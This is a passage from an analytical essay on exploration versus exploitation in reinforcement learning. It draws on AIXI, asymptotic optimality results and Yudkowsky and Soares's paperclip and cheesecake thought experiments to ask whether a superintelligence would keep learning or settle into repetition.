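Now suppose the agent tries the doubtful button at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The probability that the button never gives a reward rises to 102/103, leaving 1/103 for all later starting steps combined. Even if the agent assumes that any future rewards would start with the next press, another trial is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455. The safe button is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries the doubtful one again.

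If the doubtful button began to give reward at step 150, the agent would get half the reward it could have had from then on, forever. Its world model would keep assigning a probability of more than 99 per cent to something false, and pressing the safe button would never produce evidence against it. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns free information, and the agent gives up half a unit of reward on each trial here.

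A more patient agent explores for longer. The same calculation shows that with a discount factor of 0.9, any failed trial from step 9 onwards is the agent's last. With a discount factor of 0.99 this is true from step 99, and with 0.999 from step 999. Making the horizon ten times longer delays the end of exploration by a factor of about ten, but exploration still ends. Stopping is reasonable by the agent's own standards. At the start it gave a probability of only 1/204 to the doubtful button first giving a reward after step 100, so it does badly only in worlds it thought very unlikely.

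### AIXI and the "good enough" effect

The agent may stop because it considers so few possibilities, so it is useful to compare it with AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. It is a reinforcement learner, meaning an agent that chooses actions, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much discounted reward as it can. Its prior gives some probability to every environment it considers and more to simpler ones. Nobody can run AIXI, because its calculations would never finish, but theorists can use it to study what an agent with unlimited computing power would do.

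Hutter conjectured that AIXI would learn to act optimally on average in any computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call the result somewhat surprising, because researchers had usually assumed that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

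Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof that uses one simple environment with two buttons. One button gives a reward of 1/2, and the other starts a detour that gives no reward and lasts longer the later it begins. A detour that starts at step t lasts until all later steps together carry at most 1/t of the discount weight that remained at step t. With a discount factor of 0.9, a detour starting at step 1,000 takes 66 steps. The argument has four steps.

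1. Suppose AIXI takes detours infinitely often. Whenever it starts one at step t, its prospects are worth at most 1/t, so at these moments they shrink towards zero.
2. A Bayesian agent learns to predict what its own behaviour will bring. AIXI's expectations at these moments must therefore shrink towards zero as well.
3. AIXI's prior gave this environment some probability w above zero. The environment predicts everything AIXI sees with certainty, so Bayes' rule never lowers that probability. If this is the true environment, AIXI can always get 1/2 by pressing the other button. Its expectations can therefore never fall below w/2.
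4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so AIXI must stop taking detours at some point.

A second environment can be identical until AIXI stops exploring, then change so that a detour leads to the maximum reward. AIXI behaves just as it did in the first environment, and gets 1/2 at every step when it could have had nearly 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that it would gain too little from exploring further.

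The proof works for any prior that gives some probability to every computable environment, so choosing a better prior of this kind would not avoid the result. But it doesn't show when the agent stops exploring, and it uses an environment in which exploring means losing almost everything the agent cares about. Leike also describes a more favourable result of Hutter's. In a world with a limited number of states, where the agent can recover from any mistake, a Bayes-optimal agent does learn to act optimally if its effective horizon keeps growing. Exploring the whole world to a given level of confidence takes a fixed number of steps, which are a shrinking share of that horizon. If the horizon stays limited, the agent can remain stuck with a false belief even in such a world.

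Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how bad such a belief can be. For any policy that a computer could follow, however pointless, they build a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI stick to it. About half of the prior's weight goes to an imaginary environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever if it ever deviates, an outcome they call "hell". A tiny share of the weight goes to the ordinary mixture of possibilities.

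Suppose the policy is to stay in one room, and the prior gives the ordinary mixture one hundredth of the weight it gives to the threatening environment. On a scale where the best possible life is worth 1, AIXI then values leaving the room at no more than about 0.0099, because it expects to get nothing unless the threat is false. It will stay as long as it expects more than 0.01 from staying. Nothing that happens in the room counts against the threat, because the threatening environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same things there. AIXI leaves only if its prospects in the room become very poor.

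Leike and Hutter designed this prior so that it would cause trouble, and a builder would avoid it. A prior can also be wrong in ways that keep an agent exploring too long. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) simulated simplified versions of AIXI in a small maze where one square dispensed rewards. An agent whose model treated every square separately kept searching after finding the dispenser, because the discovery gave it no evidence about the other squares. An agent that knew there was only one dispenser stopped looking and earned more.

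Even so, an agent with a dogmatic prior can update perfectly and still keep a false belief, because it has no reason to test that belief. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not, in general, the results of actions it never takes.

In all these cases the agent stops exploring when it judges, based on a world model that may be wrong, that further learning isn't worthwhile. An agent's loss of interest in a subject is therefore poor evidence that it understands the subject. Greater intelligence should help, since a better reasoner can often get evidence without risky trials and may start with more sensible probabilities. But a superintelligence might still stop before it had learned everything useful, because some useful facts may be discoverable only through experiments that it had reasonably judged a waste of effort.

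### Agents built never to stop

Theorists have also designed agents to avoid this kind of failure. Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for such agents, both based on an agent's shortfall, which is the difference between the most reward any agent could expect from its present position and the reward it can expect if it keeps behaving as it does. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero in every environment in some class, such as all computable ones. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time tends to zero in each of those environments. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, provided they become rare enough.

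Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two buttons, one that pays 1 unit two-thirds of the time and one that pays it one-third of the time. A strongly optimal agent must press the better button with a probability that tends to 1. A weakly optimal agent only needs its share of presses on the better button to tend to 1, so it could still press the worse button with certainty on occasional steps.

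Both standards require the agent to explore infinitely often, because an environment might change just after the agent stopped exploring. Leike argues that the agent must also sometimes explore for an entire effective horizon without a break, because a better option may pay off only after a long run of unrewarding steps.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent that always does the same thing in the same circumstances is strongly optimal in every computable environment, even if none of the environments involve chance. Suppose pressing "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", or it would keep falling short of the best possible reward. But another computable environment looks the same to this agent, except that a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 on later presses. The agent never discovers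 this because it never makes that run. An agent that acts partly at random can avoid this problem, because its probability of starting a long run can tend to zero while it still keeps making long runs indefinitely.

Simple random exploration is not enough. Suppose an agent tries something random at step t with probability 1/t, and a feature of its world can be observed only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. On average, the agent will explore at just one of these steps in its endless life, and it may well explore at none of them. Cohen and colleagues describe three more careful designs that work in all computable environments: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq.

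The oldest method is Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933 for problems like the gambler's. The agent draws one environment at random from those it considers possible, each with a chance equal to its current probability. It acts as if that environment were real for an effective horizon, then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero, and gives an intuitive reason. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it gets less reward than it expected and learns from that. If it draws one that is too pessimistic, it may learn nothing. But the true environment never loses all its probability, so the agent will sometimes draw that one, or one much like it, and do better than the pessimistic environments predict.

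In the example with two buttons, an agent using Thompson sampling would keep trying the doubtful button after the failed trial at step 100, because it would still assign a probability of 1/103 to the button starting to give rewards later. After enough time had passed, about one in every hundred draws would be an environment where the button had already started giving rewards, and the agent would then press it. The agent would eventually find out if the button had started giving rewards at step 150, but if the button never did, the agent would keep wasting occasional trials forever, though less and less often.

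BayesExp and Inq borrow their method of exploring from agents that Orseau and others designed to seek only knowledge. An information-seeking agent chooses the actions it expects to yield the most information. It can predict that its probabilities will change but not in which direction, because if it knew the direction it would already have changed them. Such an agent values knowledge terminally and has no use for rewards, so it never has to choose between exploring and exploiting.

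How well such an agent explores depends on what it seeks. An earlier type, the entropy-seeking agent, looks for observations that it can't predict. In Aslanides's simulations, entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring the maze when they found a source of random noise, which was always unpredictable but taught them nothing. The information-seeking agent explored normally, because noise didn't change its beliefs about how the world works. At step 200, long after it had visited every square it could reach, it still had a little to learn about how likely some squares were to give rewards.

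BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, calculates at each step how much information it could expect to gain by exploring. If that is above a threshold, it follows an information-seeking policy for an effective horizon. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, so the agent becomes willing to explore for smaller and smaller gains. BayesExp is weakly optimal, provided its effective horizon doesn't grow too quickly. Inq explores with a probability that depends on the information it could expect to gain from bursts of exploration of different lengths. It is strongly optimal with geometric discounting.

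Both designs rely on the fact that an agent may have only a limited amount to learn. The entropy of a prior measures, in bits, how uncertain the agent is about which environment is the true one, and on average the agent can't gain more information about this than it lacked at the start. In the example with two buttons, the prior's entropy is about 2.5 bits, so the agent can expect to gain at most 2.5 bits, however much it explores. If it explored only when it expected to gain at least a tenth of a bit, it could expect to explore no more than 25 times. With any finite-entropy prior, the gain from further exploration tends to zero, so Inq's probability of exploring also tends to zero and BayesExp's bursts become rarer.

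Even a machine that values knowledge for its own sake could find less and less to learn, though it would still want to learn. This would happen if it wants information about which environment it is in and its prior has finite entropy. The limit applies to the rules by which the world works. A machine that wanted to know every event those rules produce could go on collecting facts for much longer.

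### Trying everything

Cohen and colleagues prove in their Try Everything lemma that, when a recognisable situation keeps coming up, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out infinitely often in that situation every procedure of finite length that a computer could follow.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a red light keeps coming on, and that the agent responds by pressing a certain button only seven times in all. Imagine a twin environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth such press, then gives the maximum reward for ever. The agent never makes the eighth press, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the twin, however, it could obtain a future worth 1 whenever the red light comes on. What it gets instead stays below 1 by some margin, so its shortfall doesn't tend to zero. But the twin is computable,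 and a strongly optimal agent must succeed in every computable environment. The agent therefore can't stop at seven presses, or at any other number. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to longer procedures by adding one step at a time.

The margin depends on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action in the true environment can bring the agent's prospects permanently close to the maximum. If the agent already had nearly everything, it would lose almost nothing by missing the twin's reward, and it could stop trying things. They note that people could cause this by deciding to give an agent nearly maximal rewards forever and making sure it knew. A mature superintelligence that had secured almost everything it wanted would be in a similar position, and the lemma would then not imply that it must keep exploring. But Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq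 try everything even when the assumption is false, because of how they schedule exploration.

Exploration can destroy an agent. Suppose a procedure has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time the agent carries it out in a situation that keeps recurring. The agent will carry it out repeatedly, and its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about one in 23,000. Over an endless life, its chance of survival is zero. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. An agent that survives must have lost every means of destroying itself, and they call such an agent incapacitated. They compare it to a patient in a mental hospital whose staff have taken away the pens. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result about dangers the agent meets regularly.

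The result depends on the agent being able to ruin itself. Much reinforcement learning research assumes that an agent can get back to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. In such environments the lemma is not a concern, because trying everything takes time but does no permanent damage. Leike proves that when agents can recover from mistakes, and under some conditions on the discounting, asymptotic optimality also keeps the total loss small compared with the time elapsed.

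### Whether an agent would want the guarantee

Asymptotic optimality is of little use to an agent that is pursuing a goal. It concerns only the limit of an endless life, so it doesn't guarantee how soon the agent will do well. It covers every computable environment, including those the agent thinks absurdly unlikely. And because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, an agent can meet the standard after ruining its prospects. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that led itself into a "hell" state with no way out would count as optimal from then on, since no other behaviour would do better there.

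Meeting the guarantee would also usually lower the agent's expected payoff. A Bayes-optimal agent, by definition, already follows the plan with the highest expected payoff, so exploring more than that plan requires cannot improve on it. In the example with two buttons, an extra trial after the failure at step 100 would lower the agent's prospects from 0.5 to at most 0.455. As a child, one of Cohen, Catt and Hutter wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful every day. An asymptotically optimal agent that considered the same possibility would eventually jump to test it. Cohen and colleagues say that AIXI's decision to stop exploring "seems like reasonable behavior" in light of their result.

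The best argument for the guarantee is that an agent's prior might be bad. Under a dogmatic prior, a Bayes-optimal agent can spend its life obeying an absurd rule that BayesExp or Thompson sampling would eventually break. But if a Bayes-optimal agent suspects that its beliefs are dogmatic, it already values exploration more, because that suspicion is part of its uncertainty. If it has no such suspicion, it sees no reason to give up reward for protection. So the guarantee appeals mainly to people outside the agent, such as designers who don't trust the beliefs they have given it.

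Designers have reason to hesitate too, since the Try Everything lemma applies to any agent with the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues propose a less ambitious agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, who could be human, choose its actions. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that in the long run Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, who need not be an expert, and that the probability of its asking for help tends to zero. Mentee never has to try something the mentor would not, so it can miss discoveries that an asymptotically optimal agent would make.

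A mature superintelligence would have less to fear from a failed experiment than an agent struggling to survive, because its resources are secure and it could try dangerous things at a distance. That removes much of the case against exploring for ever, but it isn't a reason to do so. Even a safe trial that needs few resources uses some that the agent could have put towards its goals.

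## The argument that a superintelligence would learn early and then repeat itself

In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the vast majority of agents that maximise expected utility would explore only as much as was efficient and spend most of their time repeating the best option they had found. He means this as a warning, because he thinks people who expect a superintelligence to fill the future with varied things are assuming that it shares a human taste for variety.

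### The paperclip maker

Yudkowsky's usual example is an imaginary AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips in existence. Its plans may be very complicated, but it judges them all by how many paperclips they produce.

1. At first the machine knows little about making paperclips or about extracting matter and energy from stars. A better method would improve everything it did afterwards, so it puts a lot of resources into research.
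2. While it looks for improvements, it uses the most efficient method it knows, as often as it can. Repetition does not bother it, because a paperclip counts for just as much if the machine has made a trillion others in the same way.
3. The research brings diminishing returns. Each new round of thinking finds a smaller improvement than the one before.
4. The machine compares these improvements with the paperclips it could make from the same resources, and moves resources from thinking to production.
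5. In the end it does almost nothing except make paperclips by the best method it knows.

The machine would still switch to a better method if it came across one. Unlike AIXI, which may stop exploring while it still has much to learn, it would stop looking only after finding nearly every improvement worth having.

Yudkowsky explains why people would hate this life by looking at what bores them. They get bored with activities such as playing the same level of a video game again and again, even if a few pixels change colour. They don't get bored with breathing, which is too simple to vary and which everything else they do depends on, or with thinking in general, which includes many different thoughts. He describes boredom as a demand for a steady supply of novelty at the level between these two, where there is still something to learn.

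He accepts that evolution may have given people boredom because it made them explore. But people now want novelty for its own sake, as a terminal value, and an agent that wanted only to explore efficiently would not need that desire. He imagines aliens without this value who spend their whole history on the most exciting level of the most exciting game they know, while unconscious machines look for a better one.

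In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky describes a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, and so replays one highly optimised experience until the end of time. He argues that leaving out a single value would be enough to spoil the future. He considers the objection that boredom must be universal because it evolved for a reason and minds without it would die out. He replies that evolution happened to produce human boredom, but other algorithms could also have made a creature explore.

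*Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) makes the warning more general. "Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for the problem of making sure that a self-improving AI, which eventually becomes superintelligent, leads to a good outcome. The paper argues that the problem is solvable but not easy, and that a wise approach would have the machine learn human values in detail and build on them. People new to the problem often propose a simple design instead, or object that nobody should constrain such a machine or needs to. In a talk online by July 2011, Yudkowsky applied the warning to boredom. He said there is an ideal way to balance exploration and exploitation, that ideal Bayesian agents will converge on it, and that it leads to a future people would find dull and worthless.

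### A billion galaxies of cheesecake

The paperclip maker has an easy goal, since engineers can calculate a good deal about paperclips without making any. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't work out in advance which recipe is best. It can rule out sugar cubes, which clearly aren't cheesecake, but it has to try the plausible recipes.

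Suppose this agent controls a billion galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that it might spend its first million years, and the resources of one galaxy, trying every plausible kind of cheesecake without eating exactly the same one twice. Once the improvements it finds and those it still expects have become infinitesimal, it stops exploring all at once, turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found, and eats that until the end of time. It knows a human would find this boring, but that doesn't affect what it wants.

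The argument also answers the worry that such an agent would stagnate technologically. While using up its galaxy, the agent would have investigated every technology with the slightest chance of helping it. A galaxy contains a great deal of matter and energy, but only a billionth of what the agent has.

They don't expect a real superintelligence to be obsessed with cheesecake. They call the example simplified and think that the preferences of real AIs would be wildly complex. The ending they describe depends on several conditions, some of which they state themselves:

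- The agent's tastes are stable. The recipe that is best after a million years is still the best after a billion.
- It places no value on variety. If each repeat of a recipe were worth 1 per cent less than the one before, the seventieth would be worth only half as much as the first, and the agent would always need new recipes.
- Its knowledge lasts. It never loses its records, and the world never changes so much that the best recipe stops working.
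- The gains from research shrink towards nothing, so the agent never has good reason to expect a much better cheesecake.
- The value of the cheesecakes adds up. An agent that cared only about how good its single best cheesecake was would have no reason to eat copies of it, and could spend almost everything on the search.

Three of these conditions concern what the agent wants. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent that didn't already value novelty would not come to value it, but that doesn't settle how often training would produce an agent that did. If real preferences are as complicated as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, some might include a liking for change. People would not necessarily enjoy the resulting future. Yudkowsky's aliens might be satisfied by a game in which only the pixels changed slightly, while a human visitor would see the same game repeated for ever.

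Complex goals alone would not keep a superintelligence learning forever. An agent with 200 unrelated goals has 200 subjects to investigate, but if the gains from studying each one shrink towards nothing, it will eventually stop investigating all of them.

### How large a research budget

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares gives a formula for how much research such an agent should do. The simple model below is an illustration and does not come from them.

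An agent has R units of resources. It spends r of them on research and the rest on production. Research determines the quality of its method, f(r), meaning how much value it gets from each unit it spends on production. The total it wants to maximise is

(R − r) · f(r)

Spending one more unit of resources on research raises the value of everything the agent later produces, but leaves one unit less for production. The agent should stop researching when the gain equals the loss, which is when (R − r) · f′(r) = f(r). Here R is the agent's total resources, r is the amount spent on research, f(r) is the value produced by each remaining unit, and f′(r) is the rate at which more research raises that value.

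Suppose quality approaches a ceiling according to f(r) = 1 − exp(−r/s), where s is the amount of research that brings quality to 63 per cent of the ceiling. Each further s closes 63 per cent of the remaining gap, so 2s brings quality to 86 per cent. The best research budget is then about s times the natural logarithm of R/s, where R is the agent's total resources. If R is a billion times s, the agent should spend about 20.7s on research, or two parts in 100 million of its resources. This brings its method to within about a billionth of the ceiling.

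Suppose instead that quality has no ceiling and grows as r^a, where a is a positive constant. The best share to spend on research is a/(1 + a), whatever R is. When a is 0.1, that share is about 9 per cent. Doubling the quality then takes 1,024 times as much research, but more resources always justify more research.

Many curves lie between these two. The table compares four of them.

| How quality grows with research | Formula | Best share for research when R/s is a billion | Best share when R/s is a billion billion |
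|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid approach to a ceiling | 1 − exp(−r/s) | 0.000002% | 0.000000000000004% |
| Slow approach to a ceiling | r/(r + s) | 0.003% | 0.0000001% |
| No ceiling, logarithmic growth | ln(1 + r/s) | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| No ceiling, power growth | (r/s)^0.1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |

One way to interpret the slow approach to a ceiling is to suppose that the cheesecake eater picks recipes at random, and that their tastiness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n recipes has an average tastiness of n/(n + 1), which is the second formula in the table, where s is the amount of resources one tasting uses. If the agent had resources for a billion cheesecakes, and the tastiness of the samples didn't count, it should taste about 31,600 recipes and then repeat the best one.

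The form of f changes how much the agent learns, but in all four cases the agent should do its research first. Suppose it planned to make a million paperclips, then study for a month and find a way to get 1 per cent more from its metal before making more. If it studied first, it would also get 1 per cent more paperclips from the metal in the first batch, and it would lose nothing. The same swap improves any plan that puts some production before some research. So even an agent with no ceiling on quality, which spends 9 per cent of its resources on research, spends the other 91 per cent repeating one method.

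The swap assumes that the agent doesn't prefer to have its paperclips sooner, learns nothing from production, and doesn't need income from production to pay for research. It also assumes that the agent can speed up research without wasting effort. If two teams working for one year learn less than one team working for two years, the agent does better to spread out some research and start production in the meantime. This may be why Yudkowsky's paperclip maker moves gradually from thinking to production, while the cheesecake eater switches all at once.

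Whether a mature superintelligence would devote two parts in 100 million or a tenth of its resources to research therefore depends on whether quality has a ceiling. For goals like paperclips, physics sets one. If a paperclip needs at least a gram of iron, a tonne of iron makes at most a million of them. A machine that already gets 990,000 from a tonne can improve by only about 1 per cent, however long it thinks. The power formula can't be right in the long run, because each 1,024-fold increase in research would double the output, and the machine would soon be making more paperclips than its iron allowed. Conservation of energy similarly limits what a machine can get from fuel.

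If quality has a ceiling, the share of resources worth spending on research shrinks as resources grow, even if quality approaches the ceiling very slowly. An agent with enough resources can spend 1 per cent on research, reach almost perfect quality and end up with nearly 99 per cent of the greatest possible total. An agent that spends more than 2 per cent can never get above 98 per cent. So 2 per cent is too much for an agent with that many resources, and the same reasoning rules out any other fixed percentage.

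Taste is a harder case than paperclips, because no law of physics specifies how much an agent could enjoy a cheesecake of a given size. A kilogram of matter can be arranged in only finitely many distinct ways, so one of them must be best, but there are far too many to try. A recipe with 50 ingredients, each in one of ten amounts, has 10⁵⁰ versions, while a galaxy with the mass of 100 billion suns contains enough matter for only about 2 × 10⁴¹ one-kilogram cheesecakes. The agent therefore has to learn from its tastings what makes a cheesecake good and predict the rest, and it stops when it no longer predicts a noticeable improvement. Those predictions could be wrong, as the gambler's are when she permanently leaves the better machine.

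The model also suggests that an uncertain agent should do much more research than it probably needs. Suppose s is one galaxy's worth of resources. With a budget of one galaxy, the eater would reach only 63 per cent of the best possible taste, and so lose more than a third of what it could have had. With a budget of 1,000 galaxies, nearly fifty times the ideal amount, it would lose only one part in a million. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of one galaxy would be right if s were about a twenty-fourth of a galaxy.

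Suppose the agent thinks s is probably one galaxy but has a 1 per cent chance of being 1,000. Suppose also that it must fix its research budget in advance. It should then devote about 9,200 galaxies to research, because the wrong budget would lose it so much more in the unlikely case. To an observer inside one of those galaxies, the agent would look insatiably curious, but it would be using less than a hundred-thousandth of what it owns.

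The size of an agent's resources, even a billion galaxies, matters here only relative to s. Under the first formula, an agent whose resources are only ten times s should spend 22 per cent of them on research. The argument for a brief early burst of learning is therefore strongest for an agent whose resources are very large compared with the difficulty of its subject, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares describe their agent.

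### Tyler on boredom as a useful habit

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, thinks the paperclip example is misleading. An agent that efficiently explores a large and mostly unknown set of possibilities will avoid sampling the same part repeatedly, and Tyler considers this the main behavioural sign of boredom. He argues that Yudkowsky's machine lacks this tendency only because Yudkowsky chose an example in which the machine has finished searching. Any agent that has to do science, develop technology and build spaceships will fail to reach its goals if it gets stuck on one thing. He concludes that boredom is a universal instrumental value, like the desire for matter and energy, and that engineers need not build it in.

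In the comments on *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, an online post announcing Yudkowsky's paper, another commenter asked Tyler whether calling this boredom wasn't like saying that efficient agents experience hunger whenever they need to eat. Tyler answered that he meant only observable behavior, such as an agent stopping a repetitive activity. He considers whether the agent feels anything irrelevant, because the dispute is about what kind of future such agents would create.

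Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of exploration and exploitation produces nothing like human boredom. Tyler responded that human boredom is how creatures with limited resources approximate the ideal kind, and complained that Yudkowsky gave little argument for his conclusion about a worthless future.

Yudkowsky and Tyler disagree less than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky's machine also avoids repetition while it is searching, and the cheesecake eater never tries the same recipe twice during its million years. Tyler says that a gold-mining agent would not get bored of digging holes, but would get bored of scientific research that didn't pay. This instrumental boredom makes an agent leave whatever has stopped being worthwhile, so once research stops being worthwhile, the agent goes back to digging.

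Another commenter pointed out that a professional poker player may have to keep playing the best strategy she knows through a year of losses. If she gave up on things because they were repetitive or unpleasant, she would abandon it too soon. The ideal kind of boredom responds to evidence that a different strategy would do better, and a run of bad luck may provide very little such evidence.

Tyler is right that nearly any agent will look restless while it has a lot to learn, so we can infer little about an AI's early behaviour from Yudkowsky's contrast between human boredom and the efficient kind. He is also right that "worthless" is a judgement about the final state, separate from the prediction that the agent will reach it, so someone could accept the prediction and not mind. Another critic of Yudkowsky observed that many people are content to win in the same way year after year, and that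 some enjoy bowling or a familiar racing game thousands of times. Others replied that such players may be noticing new details each time, or enjoying the company. Even a devoted bowler would probably not want a billion galaxies of identical frames. But neither of Tyler's points shows that the search would go on for ever, which he needs to show to avoid the conclusion that the agent would end up repeating itself.

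### Learning to cross a galaxy

Expanding through space is useful for almost any goal that needs matter and energy. Tyler argues that learning to do it well will take a very long time, because the experiments are so large. An agent that explored first and exploited later would have to wait for the results, so he thinks a neat division between exploring and exploiting makes little sense.

Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about how much matter and energy a galaxy contains is only a partial answer, because it covers the resources the experiments would use but not the time they would take. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy to ours, is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light would need at least that long to get there, and its report would take another 2.5 million years to come back. At the end of the cheesecake eater's million years of research, a probe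 launched on the first day would be less than halfway there.

Tyler is therefore right that exploration and exploitation would overlap. The agent would send out probes built to its best design so far, study their progress and improve the next ones. It could also continue its cheesecake research at home while the probes travelled, and radio them the results. This learning could continue for hundreds of millions of years without delaying anything.

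But slow experiments are also less useful. A report that takes five million years to arrive can improve only the launches the agent has not yet made. If the agent has good reason to send most of its probes early, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, it will have made most of its launch decisions before the report arrives. It would not run an experiment whose report arrived after the last launch.

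Expanding its territory does not restart the agent's research either, provided it foresaw the expansion, because R in the model includes everything the agent expects to own. Only a surprise changes the calculation, and even then not by much if quality has a ceiling. If the agent finished its research under the first formula and then discovered that it had twice the resources it had expected, it should do another 0.7s of study.

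So Tyler's argument changes when learning would give way to repetition and makes the transition less sharp. A successor that went on learning for a billion years would disappoint people's hopes much less than one that learned for a few centuries. But it would still use only a small share of its resources for learning and spend most of its existence repeating what it had learned, unless something kept making its knowledge out of date or left it in doubt about whether it had succeeded.

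### Search that avoids repetition

Another objection, from a critic of *Value is Fragile*, draws on the theory of search. He mentions Lévy flights, patterns of movement that combine many short steps with occasional long jumps. He says fruit flies looking for food and coastguards looking for people lost at sea both use them because they are mathematically optimal. He sees boredom as an approximation to the best way to explore, and thinks a superintelligence would have a better approximation and therefore a better form of boredom.

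When a coastguard searches for a lost boat, the optimal pattern avoids places she has already checked, because the boat is unlikely to be there. Once she finds the boat, she stops searching. If she then had to bring back a hundred passengers and could carry ten at a time, she would fly the same direct route ten times, since varying it would only waste fuel. The reason for avoiding places she has checked doesn't apply to a place where she knows there is something she wants.

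The same critic argues that the universe may be too rich for any agent to finish searching. Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of problem are undecidable, meaning no single procedure can solve every case. If any of these problems matter for filling the universe with paperclips, he says, even a perfect paperclip maker will have an infinite supply of interesting mathematics to work on.

Another commenter answered with examples from games. Strong players of the board game Go often finish off a weak opponent with dull, regular patterns of stones. Computers have calculated perfect play for chess positions with few pieces left, and the moves follow no strategy that people can recognise or admire. He describes the range of strategies in many games as a diamond, because beginners have few coherent ways of playing, middling players have many, and players near perfection have few again. *Elden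 Ring* was designed to give even experts many hours of difficulty, but players racing to finish it have found a way to do so in under seven minutes, largely by running through a few doors and twitching on the spot. He grants that working out such a trick can be fascinating, but players work it out once and then repeat it in every later run, because the game doesn't change.

These examples show only that excellent play is sometimes monotonous. They come from games with fixed rules, and the critic suggested that perfect play might stay interesting in other games, such as the mathematical contest to find the longest-running computer program of a given size that eventually stops. He also conceded that a paperclip maker would be far less interesting if it found a quick physical trick for turning the universe into paperclips.

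The reply to the point about undecidable problems is stronger. A proof of undecidability shows that no single method works for every case, but an agent meets only particular cases and can often avoid the hard ones. A paperclip maker that couldn't determine whether one furnace design would ever jam could choose another that it understood completely. The infinite supply of unsolved mathematics would matter to it only if solving more would yield more paperclips than it could have made with the same effort. Where a known method already comes within a billionth of the physical limit on output, no theorem could improve output by more than that.

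## What could keep learning worthwhile for ever

A mature superintelligence might go on learning because the stakes are large. If it makes enough paperclips, an improvement of one part in a billion yields a great many more, so it may find that improvement worth years of study. It might also go on learning if the world keeps changing, or if it doubts that it has met its goal, has reasoning left to finish, or is unsure what its goals are. All of these reasons can run out, and they support different kinds of learning. Some would lead it to investigate things it had never thought about, while others would only make it repeat the same check.

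### Larger stakes

With a million tonnes of ore to process, the refinery manager should pay 1,000 units for a conclusive test if she gives the new process more than one chance in 20,000 of being good. That threshold falls in proportion as the stakes rise, so with a trillion tonnes it is one chance in 20 billion.

The last column of the table shows how much evidence it takes to bring her probability below the threshold, assuming that she starts by giving the new process one chance in ten and can buy only the test that is right 80 per cent of the time, at 1,000 units a run. Each unfavourable result divides the odds on the new process by four, and each favourable one multiplies them by four. Once her probability is below the threshold, even a conclusive test at that price would not be worth buying, so no series of weaker tests would be either.

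| Ore to process | Smallest probability worth a conclusive test | Surplus of unfavourable results at which she should certainly stop |
|---|---|---|
| A million tonnes | 0.00005 | 6 |
| A billion tonnes | 0.00000005 | 11 |
| A trillion tonnes | 0.00000000005 | 16 |

Multiplying the stakes by a million therefore raises the surplus she could need by ten. On any single question, large stakes make an agent more thorough but don't keep it interested for much longer.

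They have a greater effect on the number of questions worth asking. Suppose the manager with a trillion tonnes receives a million different proposals for new processes and gives each a one-in-a-billion chance of being good. A manager with a million tonnes would ignore them all. For the larger refinery, each conclusive test has an expected benefit of 20,000 units and costs 1,000, so she should test every proposal, even though all million would fail in 999 cases out of 1,000. The tests would cost a billion units, which is one part in 100,000 of what the refinery will produce.

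She chooses proposals by what they might yield, so she would not test a process that was certain to give exactly 100 units a tonne, however strange its chemistry. Anyone watching her would still take her testing for boundless curiosity, and it does share curiosity's breadth and tolerance of failure.

She stops testing when no remaining proposal has more than one chance in 20 billion of working. She also has less to gain from testing as the ore runs out. Information about the new process is worth at most 13.3 units a tonne, so once fewer than 75 tonnes remain, a test that costs 1,000 units isn't worth running, however likely the process is to work.

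Only unlimited stakes would remove the threshold altogether. If the ore never ran out and the manager valued distant yields as much as immediate ones, any chance of an improvement would be worth any finite cost. If she also couldn't test and produce at the same time, she would always choose another test over starting work, which is absurd because she would never produce anything. A superintelligence is unlikely to face unlimited stakes, because the expansion of the universe limits how much matter it can ever reach.

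### A changing world

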